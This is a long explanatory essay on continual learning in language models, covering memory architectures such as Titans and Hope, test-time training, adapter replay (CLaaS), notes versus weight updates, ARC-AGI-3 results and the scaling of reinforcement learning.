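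### Titans: a memory that trains while it reads

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each new token, a transformer's attention layers retrieve relevant information from earlier tokens in the context. This gives excellent recall, but each token takes more computation as the context grows. Feed-forward layers alternate with the attention layers and store much of what the model learned in training.

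Titans, a design from Google, limits attention to a short stretch of text and adds a small network, M, to remember the rest. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, train M while the model reads. The model turns each token xₜ into a key, which works like a label, and a value, the content to store under that label:

kₜ = xₜW_K and vₜ = xₜW_V

The memory should return the value when it receives the key, so its error is

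ℓ(M; xₜ) = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

The gradient of this error is large when the token is surprising, meaning that the memory got the pair badly wrong. Two more equations use the gradient to update the memory:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Here θ sets the step size. The momentum term, ηₜSₜ₋₁, carries part of the previous update forward, so a surprising moment keeps affecting the memory for a few tokens. The decay rate, α, makes old content fade, which frees space.

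Suppose the memory is a single number, m, which starts at 0 and multiplies each key. The first token has a key and value of 1. The gradient is −2, so with θ = 0.1 the update raises m to 0.2. The next token has a key and value of 0, so it causes no error. With momentum η = 0.5 and decay α = 0.1, m still rises, to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. If the next two tokens are the same, m rises again on the first and falls on the second, when decay outweighs momentum.

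Ordinary training fixes W_K and W_V before use and teaches the model to set θ, η and α for each token. Only the memory, M, changes during use. For each new segment of text, the version that works best on long texts retrieves relevant information from M, places it before the segment, and applies attention to both.

Titans did well against other designs of its size. The largest version averaged 52.5% on eight tests of language and common sense, against 48.6% for a transformer. In another test, the model had to find one item hidden in about 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. On the hardest version of this test, Titans found the item 95.2% of the time, and three rival designs with compressed memories never found it. Behrouz and colleagues also tested the memory without attention. Its long-context accuracy was 92.7%, which fell to 85.6% without decay and 87.1% without momentum.

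It is less clear that the memory can learn anything durable. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design because Google had not released its code. The memory improved their models too. But when they froze the rest of the network and trained only the memory on new text, 50 passes changed the accuracy only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly made it worse. They suspect that the frozen parts kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Their language model was tiny and guessed fewer than 6% of hidden words correctly, so a larger one might do better.

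A follow-up from October, *Decision Titan* (2026), adds this kind of memory to an agent that learns from recorded behaviour. The method worked in a maze where the agent had to remember information for up to 100 steps, a much smaller problem than the original paper's.

### Training on the text itself

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, leave out the separate memory and the key-value error. Their model is an ordinary transformer whose attention covers only the last 8,000 or so tokens. While reading, it keeps training to predict the next token, as it did in pretraining. After each batch of about 1,000 tokens, it averages the gradient of the usual penalty over the batch and takes a step:

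Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient over batch i)

Anything that has slipped out of the attention window can then influence the model only through its weights.

In a small demonstration, updating a normally trained model this way was only slightly better than not updating it at all. Tandon and colleagues fixed this with meta-learning, which here means training a model to be good at learning. For each training document, they let the model update itself from start to finish, added up its penalties, and adjusted the starting weights, W₀, to reduce the total. In the same demonstration, the resulting model did almost as well as one with full attention.

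The method also guards against forgetting by updating only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network during reading, and by pairing each of those layers with a frozen one that keeps what the model learned in pretraining.

At three billion parameters, the model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and it kept that advantage up to 128,000 tokens, roughly a 300-page book. It was also 2.7 times faster at that length. However, it is poor at exact recall, so it is fine for understanding a long report but not for remembering an account number. Tandon and colleagues compare it to someone who remembers the ideas in an old lecture but not the lecturer's first word.

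Titans and end-to-end training both change a model's weights during use, but Behrouz and colleagues argue in their later paper that methods of this kind are a form of in-context learning, because what the model learns doesn't persist once the context is gone. Such a model can update its weights throughout one conversation and still start the next from the original weights. A company could save the updated weights, but then the model might forget what it learned in one conversation as the next overwrites it.

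### Hope, and learning two languages in turn

*Nested Learning* tries to fill the gap between weights that change constantly and weights that never change. In a released transformer, attention adapts to every token and the feed-forward layers stay frozen. Hope, the design proposed in the paper, replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Block l, with weights θ⁽ˡ⁾, waits until it has processed C⁽ˡ⁾ tokens and then makes one update from all of them:

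θ⁽ˡ⁾ ← θ⁽ˡ⁾ − Σ η∇L, summed over the last C⁽ˡ⁾ tokens

For example, one block might update every 500 tokens and another every 8,000. If new material overwrites something in the fast block, the slower one may still hold it. The fast block can also recover it, because training lets the slower levels shape its starting weights. The full version of Hope replaces attention with a modified Titans memory that learns to adjust its own keys, values and learning rates.

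For the most relevant tests, Behrouz and colleagues put these blocks into Llama 3, an existing transformer from Meta, kept its attention, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, the model translated phrases into English from Manchu, a nearly extinct language of north-eastern China, and Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers. Both languages would have been very rare in its pretraining data. The researchers first put material on one language at a time in the model's context and had it translate from that language. Then they gave it material on both, one after the other, before it translated from either.

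Plain Llama 3 did reasonably well when it had to learn only one language. When it had to learn both, its scores fell almost to what it could do from pretraining alone. Adding blocks with more update rates steadily reduced this drop. With three extra levels, the model learned both languages nearly as well as plain Llama learned each one separately.

This is the best evidence so far that changing weights at several speeds can let a language model retain new knowledge. But the test used a sequence of only two languages, and Dziadzio and colleagues found that other methods failed only after long sequences. Behrouz and colleagues published the scores only as points on a chart, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. They also compared Hope with in-context learning in a fairly small model. A leading model with a larger context window might keep the two languages apart without changing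 its weights.

The same blocks did better than several rival methods at learning to sort text into new categories, such as 77 kinds of customer question at a bank. Hope without attention is still weak at exact recall. In a test of retrieving one of several labelled items hidden in 16,000 tokens, it scored 14.8%, compared with 61.4% for a transformer and 60.8% for Hope with attention. This suggests that the new blocks would work best as an addition to attention.

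Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning already existed and that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He said people still have to feed the model neatly packaged data. A new employee has to work out which experiences contain a lesson, and no test of Hope measured that ability. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, how far the work goes towards continual learning, he said it might be enough but that he doubted it.

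### Lessons that outlast the conversation

Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta published in 2025, is one method designed to make lasting changes to a model. Part of the language model is a huge table of small memory slots, and each token uses only a few of them. When the model reads a new fact, the method trains only the slots that the fact activates much more than ordinary pretraining text does. A slot for general grammar would be active all the time, so the method leaves it unchanged.

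In one experiment, researchers taught a model new facts, then retested it on an older set of questions. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced its score on the older questions by 89%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, reduced it by 71%. Sparse memory fine-tuning reduced it by only 11% and taught the new facts equally well. The improvement is very large, but looking up facts is the easiest case for a method that stores knowledge in separate slots. Learning to negotiate or to debug an unfamiliar program probably changes how many pieces of knowledge work together, and this test provides little evidence about that kind of learning.

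In *CLaaS* (continual learning as a service), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a skill by replaying its own experience. The system records each attempt the model makes in use, along with a reward measuring how well it went. Meanwhile, a separate process repeatedly trains a LoRA adapter on random batches of these records, and the system loads the adapter into the model while it keeps running. The system discards records once they are too old.

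CLaaS could help with Patel's worry about work that nobody can retry, because it attempts each scenario only once and learns more from that attempt by training on the record several times.

Fallah and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. It had to follow several complicated rules while a second model sent it messages designed to make it break them, changing tactics as Qwen3-8B improved. The researchers ran 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, and after each group they tested Qwen3-8B on all five groups.

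| Method | Score on groups not yet seen | Average drop from a group's best score | Final score on all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | not applicable | not applicable | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| CLaaS, best standard reinforcement learning method | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| CLaaS with self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

Self-distillation uses written feedback by training the model, roughly, to answer without the feedback as it would have answered after reading it. The final score overstates the performance of every version of CLaaS, because by then the model had trained on all 100 scenarios. The 61.2% on scenarios it hadn't seen is a fairer figure, and is still more than double the score from examples in the context.

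Learning that much from 100 scenarios is impressive, and much of the benefit to new scenarios came after the first 20. But the model may have learned to use an ability it already had, since it followed the rules 54.3% of the time when it faced no such attacker. The test also covered only one kind of task, and Fallah and colleagues didn't report whether the model got worse at anything else. Replay has limits too. With the simpler reinforcement learning method in their age test, keeping records for longer improved the model up to 25 updates, but at 50 training became unstable because the old records came from a model that behaved differently.

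Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026), in *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, leave the main model unchanged. After each mathematics problem, their system trains a memory, a short string of numbers that goes in front of the model's input and is about 0.001% of the model's size. The system doesn't need the right answer for this, because it has the model solve the problem many times and treats the most common answer as correct. When a similar problem comes up, the system retrieves the closest memory and has the model answer with and without it. If the answers differ, a separate verifier chooses between them.

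The separate memories worked better on hard mathematics than putting old solutions in the context, and they also helped with problems from other collections. Because each memory is separate, a new one can't overwrite an old one, but the lessons also never combine into a broader understanding. Dorovatas and colleagues leave merging the memories to future work. Some memories made the answers worse, so the system needs the verifier.

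### How small the tests are

| Method | Largest model in the main tests | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Titans | 760 million parameters | 30 billion tokens |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | roughly 1 billion | new facts and documents for question answering |
| Hope, from scratch | 1.3 billion | 100 billion tokens |
| End-to-end test-time training | 3 billion | 164 billion tokens |
| Hope's blocks in Llama 3 | 8 billion | 15 billion tokens after normal pretraining |
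| CLaaS | 8 billion | 100 scenarios |
| Continual backpropagation | small networks for image recognition and simulated robots | thousands of short tasks |

If the rumours about Claude Mythos are right, it is more than a thousand times larger than any model in this table. It is unclear whether size makes continual learning easier. Lampinen cites studies in which larger and wider networks forget less, partly because different tasks interfere less with one another's weights. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, and more so in larger models. He adds that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

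Fallah and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which larger language models instead forgot more during continued training. The models had about one to seven billion parameters, and Luo and colleagues suggested that the larger ones may have lost more because they had more to lose. Both sets of findings can be right, since they differ in what the models learned and how researchers measured forgetting. Settling the question would require training much larger models on the same sequence of lessons.

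No lab appears to have published such a test or released a leading model that keeps changing its weights for each user. The 2026 essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that no frontier model at the time could learn by changing its weights during use. It adds that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has mentioned Titans as a possible part of future Gemini models. Labs reveal little about the design of their best models, so one may have gone further in private.

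Some released products change their weights in more limited ways. Cursor Tab keeps learning from its users, but they all get the same update. Google's Vertex AI lets customers train a LoRA adapter for Gemini. The customer has to decide what to teach the model and when, so the customised model stays fixed after training.

Labs have reasons besides technical difficulty to freeze their models. Separate weights for each user would be expensive to serve, and a model that learns from its users can learn bad behaviour from them. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned, according to Transformer, that safety tests done before release may no longer apply once a model has changed. The lack of a product that keeps updating its weights is therefore weaker evidence of a missing algorithm than it first appears.

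Some people inside the labs expected faster progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested continual learning is easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. By early December, there was no public evidence of such a solution for learning in the weights, though leading models had become better at learning from notes.

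### Whether forgetting is the real problem

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Their main argument, the "big world hypothesis", is that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore only an approximation that will be wrong in places as its circumstances change, so the agent has to keep correcting it. A delivery robot may have an excellent general model of streets and still need to learn that a particular gate sticks in wet weather.

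Sutton and Javed conclude that learning should never stop, and they call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton objects to the phrase "continual learning" because until recently nobody would have thought there was any other kind. The company aims to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

The hypothesis gives a good reason to expect that an agent will always have more to learn, but it doesn't show that the agent must store what it learns in its weights. The robot could write a note about the gate. Sutton and Javed's argument also requires that much of what people learn from experience is too subtle or too extensive for notes, which is plausible for physical skills but less obvious for office work. Their objection to synthetic data also seems too strong. Yang and colleagues' generated text and Dreamer 4's imagined practice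 both helped, though both projects started with large amounts of real data.

Lampinen agrees that forgetting is fixable but thinks the field spent too long on it. Researchers mostly trained small networks from scratch on long lists of separate tasks, and invented elaborate methods to stop one task from damaging another. He argues that scale and pretraining have since removed much of the problem without those methods. Even in the older experiments, the network's inner layers often still held information about the earlier task, and retraining only the final layer restored much of the performance. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) similarly argues that the field should look beyond its standard test, in which a classifier learns a few new categories at a time. Kanan said in 2022 that the biggest open questions were not about forgetting.

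Lampinen thinks cumulative learning is missing, where each thing learned makes the next one easier. A mathematician who already knows hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they don't pick up a new field as quickly or reliably as that experience might suggest. They can learn a lot within a context, but there is no general method for carrying what they learn into later work.

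A model could forget nothing and still learn its hundredth task as slowly as its first, so tests of forgetting don't show whether earlier learning makes later learning easier. Hope's language test mostly measures whether learning Kalamang damages the model's Manchu, not whether knowing Manchu makes Kalamang easier to learn or whether knowing either one makes a third language easier. The sparse memory fine-tuning experiments also measure forgetting. CLaaS comes closer to testing whether earlier learning helps, since practice on some scenarios improved performance on new ones, but all the scenarios were of the same kind.

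Lampinen sees two ways forward. The first is to combine existing methods. A model would write notes, work out what follows from them, look them up when needed, and later train on them so that the knowledge ends up in its weights. The obstacles are mostly cost and engineering. The second is to drop the sharp line between context and weights, which may be a mistake. In the brain, connections change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime, and memories of particular events can matter within a minute or after decades. Fast and slow learning work together throughout. If AI systems need the same thing, adding a nightly training run to a frozen model won't be enough. Hope is an early attempt at this more radical design.

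The evidence doesn't yet favour either. The gains from CLaaS suggest that a few updates to a small adapter can improve a model substantially, which supports the first. Di Nepi and colleagues failed to train a memory on its own, which suggests that the parts of a network may need to learn together. This supports the second, but their model was very small.

No one has shown that a capable AI system has to keep changing its weights after release. Lampinen says that continual learning isn't obviously necessary for any particular goal, and that language models can make discoveries in fields they would learn more slowly than a mathematician would. The strongest direct evidence for updating weights is the gap between 61.2% and 28.3% in CLaaS. But the lower score came from an eight-billion-parameter model that did slightly worse overall with examples in its context than without them. Leading models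 now use their context much better, so the comparison would have to include them to show that frozen weights are a serious handicap.

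## Whether longer contexts and more training are enough

The simplest answer is that deep learning is missing nothing. Developers would keep training models much as they do now, and each model would learn its job from its context and notes while its weights stayed frozen.

### Six months of work in notes

The developer pays for training only once, so how much a model can learn within a session matters most, and sessions are getting longer. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long-context inference* reports that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year and leading models are getting much better at using them.

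Raw experience would still overflow a context window of a million tokens, so the model would have to take notes. After each task, it would write a few short reminders that stay in its context permanently, such as that the company prefers German. It would put longer explanations in files that it can search. Suppose the model sets aside half of its window for the task in hand, does ten tasks a day, and adds 1,000 tokens of reminders after each one. The other half of the window lasts for

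500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

If the model adds only 1,000 tokens of notes a day, the context lasts 500 days. By then the developer will probably have released a better model, which can take over the notes, shorten them, and delete anything its training already covered. Programmers already do this on a small scale with coding agents, by keeping a short file of standing instructions that points to longer documentation.

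Ordinary reinforcement learning could improve the notes. One copy of the model would do a task and write notes, and a fresh copy would use them on other tasks. The reward would be based on how well both copies did, with a small penalty for length. Some of the later tasks should be unrelated to the notes, so that the model also learns when to ignore them. This is only a sketch, but it involves no new kind of algorithm.

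Human learning may also be the wrong standard. *do we need models to be continuous learners?* recounts that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert answered Patel by comparing AI to a Boeing 747, which is useful although it doesn't fly like a bird. An AI with excellent notes might likewise be a good employee without learning like a person. The comparison is a fair reason not to insist on copying the brain, but it doesn't show that notes work well enough.

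Patel doubts that notes can teach someone a skill. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he imagines a student who tries a saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to another student who has never played one. The analogy is weaker for office work, where much of what a new employee lacks is plain information, such as who approves refunds.

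### How a model learns without changing its weights

In-context learning depends heavily on the attention layers. For each token in the context, an attention layer stores a key, kᵢ, and a value, vᵢ. A new token produces a query, q, and the layer adds up the stored values, counting those with matching keys more heavily:

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

The weights that produce the queries, keys and values stay fixed while the model processes text, but the keys and values it stores depend on that text and affect its later behavior.

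This can do the same work as training. Suppose the context says that one coin buys 3 apples and two coins buy 6, and then asks how many apples four coins buy. Training could fit a single weight, w, which multiplies the number of coins. If w starts at 0, the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.2, one step of gradient descent gives

w = 0.2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 3

and the answer is 3 × 4 = 12. A simplified attention layer, which uses q·kᵢ directly without the exponentials, can get there without w. It stores the coins as keys and the apples as values, and uses 4 as the query:

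0.2 × [3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4)] = 12

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, from March 2026, Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, and cites a 2022 paper by von Oswald and colleagues on how it does so. Each further update needs at least one more layer, so a model with a hundred layers could imitate at most about a hundred updates before producing its next token.

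The keys and values also take up a lot of memory. Patel's example is Llama 3 70B, an older open model, which stores 320 kilobytes for every token of context. Its 70 billion weights take up 16 bits each and hold what it learned from 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 0.075 bits per token. Context therefore uses about 35 million times as much storage per token as training does. By his estimate an hour of video is about a million tokens, so a thousand hours of screen recordings, or roughly six months of work, would need

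10⁹ × 320 KB = 320 terabytes

for a single user. Newer designs store context more compactly, and Patel doesn't think architecture is the main obstacle. His deeper objection is that people benefit from compressing what they learn. He mentions rare people who can recall random tables of numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors.

### Whether a frozen model can imitate a learner

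Byrnes argues that context can't replace weight updates when a learner has to build new knowledge on top of other new knowledge. He imagines training a transformer to predict the moves of a deep Q network, an early kind of game-playing agent, as that agent goes from random play to expertise at the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights. To keep imitating the agent, the transformer would have to reproduce with fixed weights what the agent achieved by repeatedly changing its own. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where a long learning process leads is to run it. He applies this to RLVR too, because a model trained that way has to work with fixed weights afterwards.

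Byrnes's main example for language models is linear algebra. He predicts that if a developer removed every trace of the subject from the training data and then put a textbook on it in the finished model's context, the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the book. Eigenvectors make no sense without matrix multiplication, which makes no sense without matrices. Each layer can build only on what lower layers have worked out, so the model would run out of layers before it understood the harder ideas. A student with the same book is equally lost on the first day, but her brain changes as she studies. After a few weeks the early chapters are easy, and she can concentrate on the later ones.

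One commenter replied that a model can write while it thinks. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so a model with L layers that writes T tokens can do up to L × T steps in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write a good explanation, and build on that. Byrnes answered that the explanation just makes the textbook longer, and the model still has to make sense of all of it from scratch for every token.

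His answer seems too strong. A conclusion can be much easier to use than the material it came from, and reinforcement learning can reward a model for writing conclusions it can easily use. The commenter's route does have a bottleneck, though, because the early layers can access previous thinking only through the words it produced. An experiment could settle how many new ideas a model can build on one another this way, but nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

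Another commenter pointed to attempts to do what Byrnes says is impossible. In one, researchers trained a transformer on another agent's learning history, and the transformer then improved much faster than that agent had. Byrnes compared this to beating a video game boss in five minutes after watching a friend take an hour to do it, where you have learned how to beat the boss rather than how to learn. He suggested withholding the later part of the agent's history and checking whether the transformer goes on to play better than anything it saw. The commenter conceded that the paper's graph did not show the transformer doing so.

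Even if Byrnes is right, his argument applies only to models with frozen weights. A system that kept training itself on its own experience would be a continual learner by his definition, though he doesn't expect language models to invent useful new concepts that way. His argument also matters less for work that needs few new concepts. The commenter who defended writing thinks AI research may be that kind of work, because the fields it draws on are already well developed and models learned them in training.

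### From puzzles to games

The best-known tests of learning from a few examples are the ARC-AGI series. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the newest version, also describes the earlier ones. In the original test, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format with rules that take people about 300 seconds to infer.

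These puzzles can be solved without changing a network's weights. Leading language models have scored above 90% on both the original test and ARC-AGI-2 by reasoning at length with frozen weights. Before that, changing the weights looked like the way to solve them. In the 2024 competition, test-time training, which trains the network a little more on the puzzle it is trying to solve, reached 53.5% on the original test. The next year's winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 also used it and scored 24%. The leading language models are far larger than the competition entries (the 2025 winner had four billion parameters), so their higher scores don't show that reasoning beats weight updates at equal size.

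Those scores may partly reflect practice. ARC-AGI's developers noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the test's code for matching numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt gave only numbers and never named the test. They suspect that models have trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, accidentally or on purpose, which would reduce the need to learn anything new during the test.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with the instruction-free games that GPT-6 Astra learned so quickly. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid, with up to five keys, an undo button and a click. The games rely on basic ideas like objects, symmetry and gravity, and contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures. To keep the games different from one another, the designers check whether one program could solve two of them while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. According to *Schema*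 (2026), there are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, with half of the hidden games used for official tests and half for a competition.

The scoring measures how much experience a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions, h, among those who finished each level. An AI that takes more actions than that, a, gets a score for the level of

(h / a)²

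so taking twice as many actions as the median person earns only 25%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count. Later levels carry more weight.

When the test came out in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows how quickly that changed.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
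| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The jump from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 is smaller than it looks. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official software discarded GPT-5.6's reasoning after every action. GPT-6 got its near-perfect score in a setup that kept the model's reasoning. In the standard setup, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to save, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large gain for two months.

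TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out how much the setup matters. With its reasoning effort set to none, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the setup that keeps its reasoning state, 34 points above its best score in the standard one. This casts doubt on the idea that notes can hold six months of work, because Astra's notes were a poor substitute for its reasoning state even in games that most people can finish in a few minutes. The better setup also condensed the history, so condensing wasn't itself the problem. Training on note-taking might close the gap.

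Leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. This surprised ARC Prize, which designed the test and had expected AI to need more exploration than people even once it could finish the games. In the better setup, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to track objects and plan moves. It cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for a human tester before bonuses.

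A longstanding objection is that these tests measure visual perception more than learning. People see a picture, whereas a model often gets a grid of numbers. The 2025 paper *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* applied the objection to the puzzles, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on the games depend on perception, not planning. If that is right, the early scores below 1% were poor evidence that models lacked a way to learn, and some of the later improvement may come from models reading the grid better.

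The new scores are still hard to reconcile with the claim that models with frozen weights can't learn quickly from interaction. But every game starts afresh, so the test doesn't measure whether playing thirty games makes the next one easier. The games also combine basic ideas that the designers expect everyone to have, so players don't need to build many layers of new concepts, which is the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind.

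### Notes and weight updates on the same lessons

Parth Asawa, a PhD student at UC Berkeley, has complained that people at AI conferences talk about how smart agents are and hardly at all about how much they learn. *Continual Learning Bench* raised the same problem. To separate the two, researchers can test a model on every task after each stage of learning. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) writes Rᵢⱼ for the score on task j after i stages, with R₀ⱼ for the original model, and calculates two averages over K tasks:

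backward transfer = average of (R_Kₖ − Rₖₖ), for k from 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = average of (Rₖ₋₁,ₖ − R₀ₖ), for k from 2 to K

Suppose a model initially scores 40% on its third task, then scores 46% after learning only the first two. That six-point gain is forward transfer, which is close to what Lampinen means by cumulative learning. If the model's score on the first task has meanwhile dropped from 70% to 60%, it has also forgotten some of what it learned.

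The study compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, don't change the weights. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE maintains a playbook of advice. Four update all the weights, including SDFT, which uses self-distillation, and GRPO, which uses standard reinforcement learning. The other two compress context into small added components or temporary weight changes.

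| What the model had to learn | Instructions and playbooks | Updates to all the weights | Compressed context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks in turn | Fast gains, mostly lost on the next task | SDFT ended at or above the starting score on all three | No steady gain |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia over about ten weeks | Largest gains, but damaged unchanged facts | GRPO gained up to 6.2 points; SDFT halved the score on unchanged facts | Hardly any effect |
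| Whether a share price rises after an annual report | Worse on future years | SDFT rose to about 62% on future years; GRPO got worse | One method steady at 55% to 58%, the other below chance on average |
| Chains of three steps in an email program | From 32.4% to 46.5%, with a 32-billion-parameter model | From 0% to 40%, by copying a stronger agent | Not tested |

No method was best in every case. SDFT trains each new version to stay close to the previous one, which helps it keep skills but hinders it when a fact has changed. GRPO was better at replacing old facts, but it learned the wrong lessons from share prices, where the reward depends heavily on luck. The 62% figure may be unreliable, because fewer future years remained at each stage and the last results rest on very few.

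The study concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings. That is fair for the methods it tested, but GEPA's forgetting comes partly from how it was set up. It carried one set of instructions from task to task, rewrote it each time, and wasn't rewarded for protecting earlier lessons. An employee who kept separate files for finance and biology wouldn't have that problem. The value of notes also depends on how well the model can write and read them, and this model was small and ran without step-by-step reasoning.

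Epoch AI found in its board-game test that leading models benefit from notes, though not yet dramatically. In the email test, both methods helped at every chain length, but success still fell towards zero by ten steps. Someone should rerun this comparison with a leading model, since the weaknesses of an eight-billion-parameter model are little evidence of what GPT-6.2 could do with a well-organised set of files.

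### Work that nobody can repeat

Notes can only add to the general ability a model brings to a job, and the case for scale depends on RLVR supplying that ability. Patel doubts that it will, because he thinks RLVR needs tasks that are both checkable and, in his word, "grindable". A coding problem is grindable because a thousand copies of a model can each attempt it in an identical copy of the software.

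He thinks this explains why AI was slow to learn to use ordinary websites and apps. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page, so developers have to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of labour. Patel expected AI to take over that labour and solve the problem, and by September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported a new best performance at computer and browser use. That fits his explanation, but it equally supports the view that more training is enough.

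Businesses and elections are harder to imitate. The result may take months or years, the situation changes in the meantime, and nobody can rerun events with one different decision to see what made the difference. The labs answer that skills learned on repeatable tasks will carry over. Dario Amodei has said that a model can get worse if it trains with short contexts and then has to work with long ones, which Patel takes as a hint that the skills may not carry over. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into this, and he probably is, since a model can fail to handle longer inputs for technical reasons unrelated to business skill.

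A better reason for doubt is that knowing your way around a workplace doesn't make you good at the work. A new model could learn from a huge context where the files are and which client is easily offended, but it might not become expert at tuning a machine that exists in only one factory. That would take practice on the machine, and no developer will build a training environment for every such machine.

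Patel proposes moving what a model learns in context into its weights. After a week of successful work, self-distillation would train the original model to act like the one with that week's experience in its context, with feedback on every token instead of one reward at the end. More speculatively, the model could "dream" by building simulations of its job and practising in them. He notes that 30% to 50% of a lab's computing goes to serving users, and that almost none of it currently improves the model. Both ideas abandon frozen weights, but they extend methods that developers already use.

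### How much more reinforcement learning can buy

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued in October 2025 that this kind of training would soon become too expensive to scale. He worked from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics contest, letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. The second line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through training would take

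100² = 10,000 times

as much reinforcement learning. Ord then compared this with pretraining. Each of the early GPT generations used about 100 times more pretraining than the last, and he cites estimates that this is worth about 1,000 times more thinking. By the same rule, a similar jump would take 1,000², or a million, times more reinforcement learning.

Early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because labs were using so little of it to begin with. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5.

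Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that this is a lot to conclude from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. Better methods can also change the slope. In one small-scale study, an improved form of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of a standard one. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December.

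Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 from cheap scaling. Progress since then has been much larger than his account suggests, but it doesn't refute his numbers, because OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to advances in pretraining and alignment as well as reinforcement learning. Ord was warning about brute-force scaling, and his argument doesn't cover what happens when developers keep improving the method and the variety of tasks, as they have been doing.

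### What the mathematics shows

This approach has gone furthest in mathematics. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. AI systems solved more of them during the autumn.

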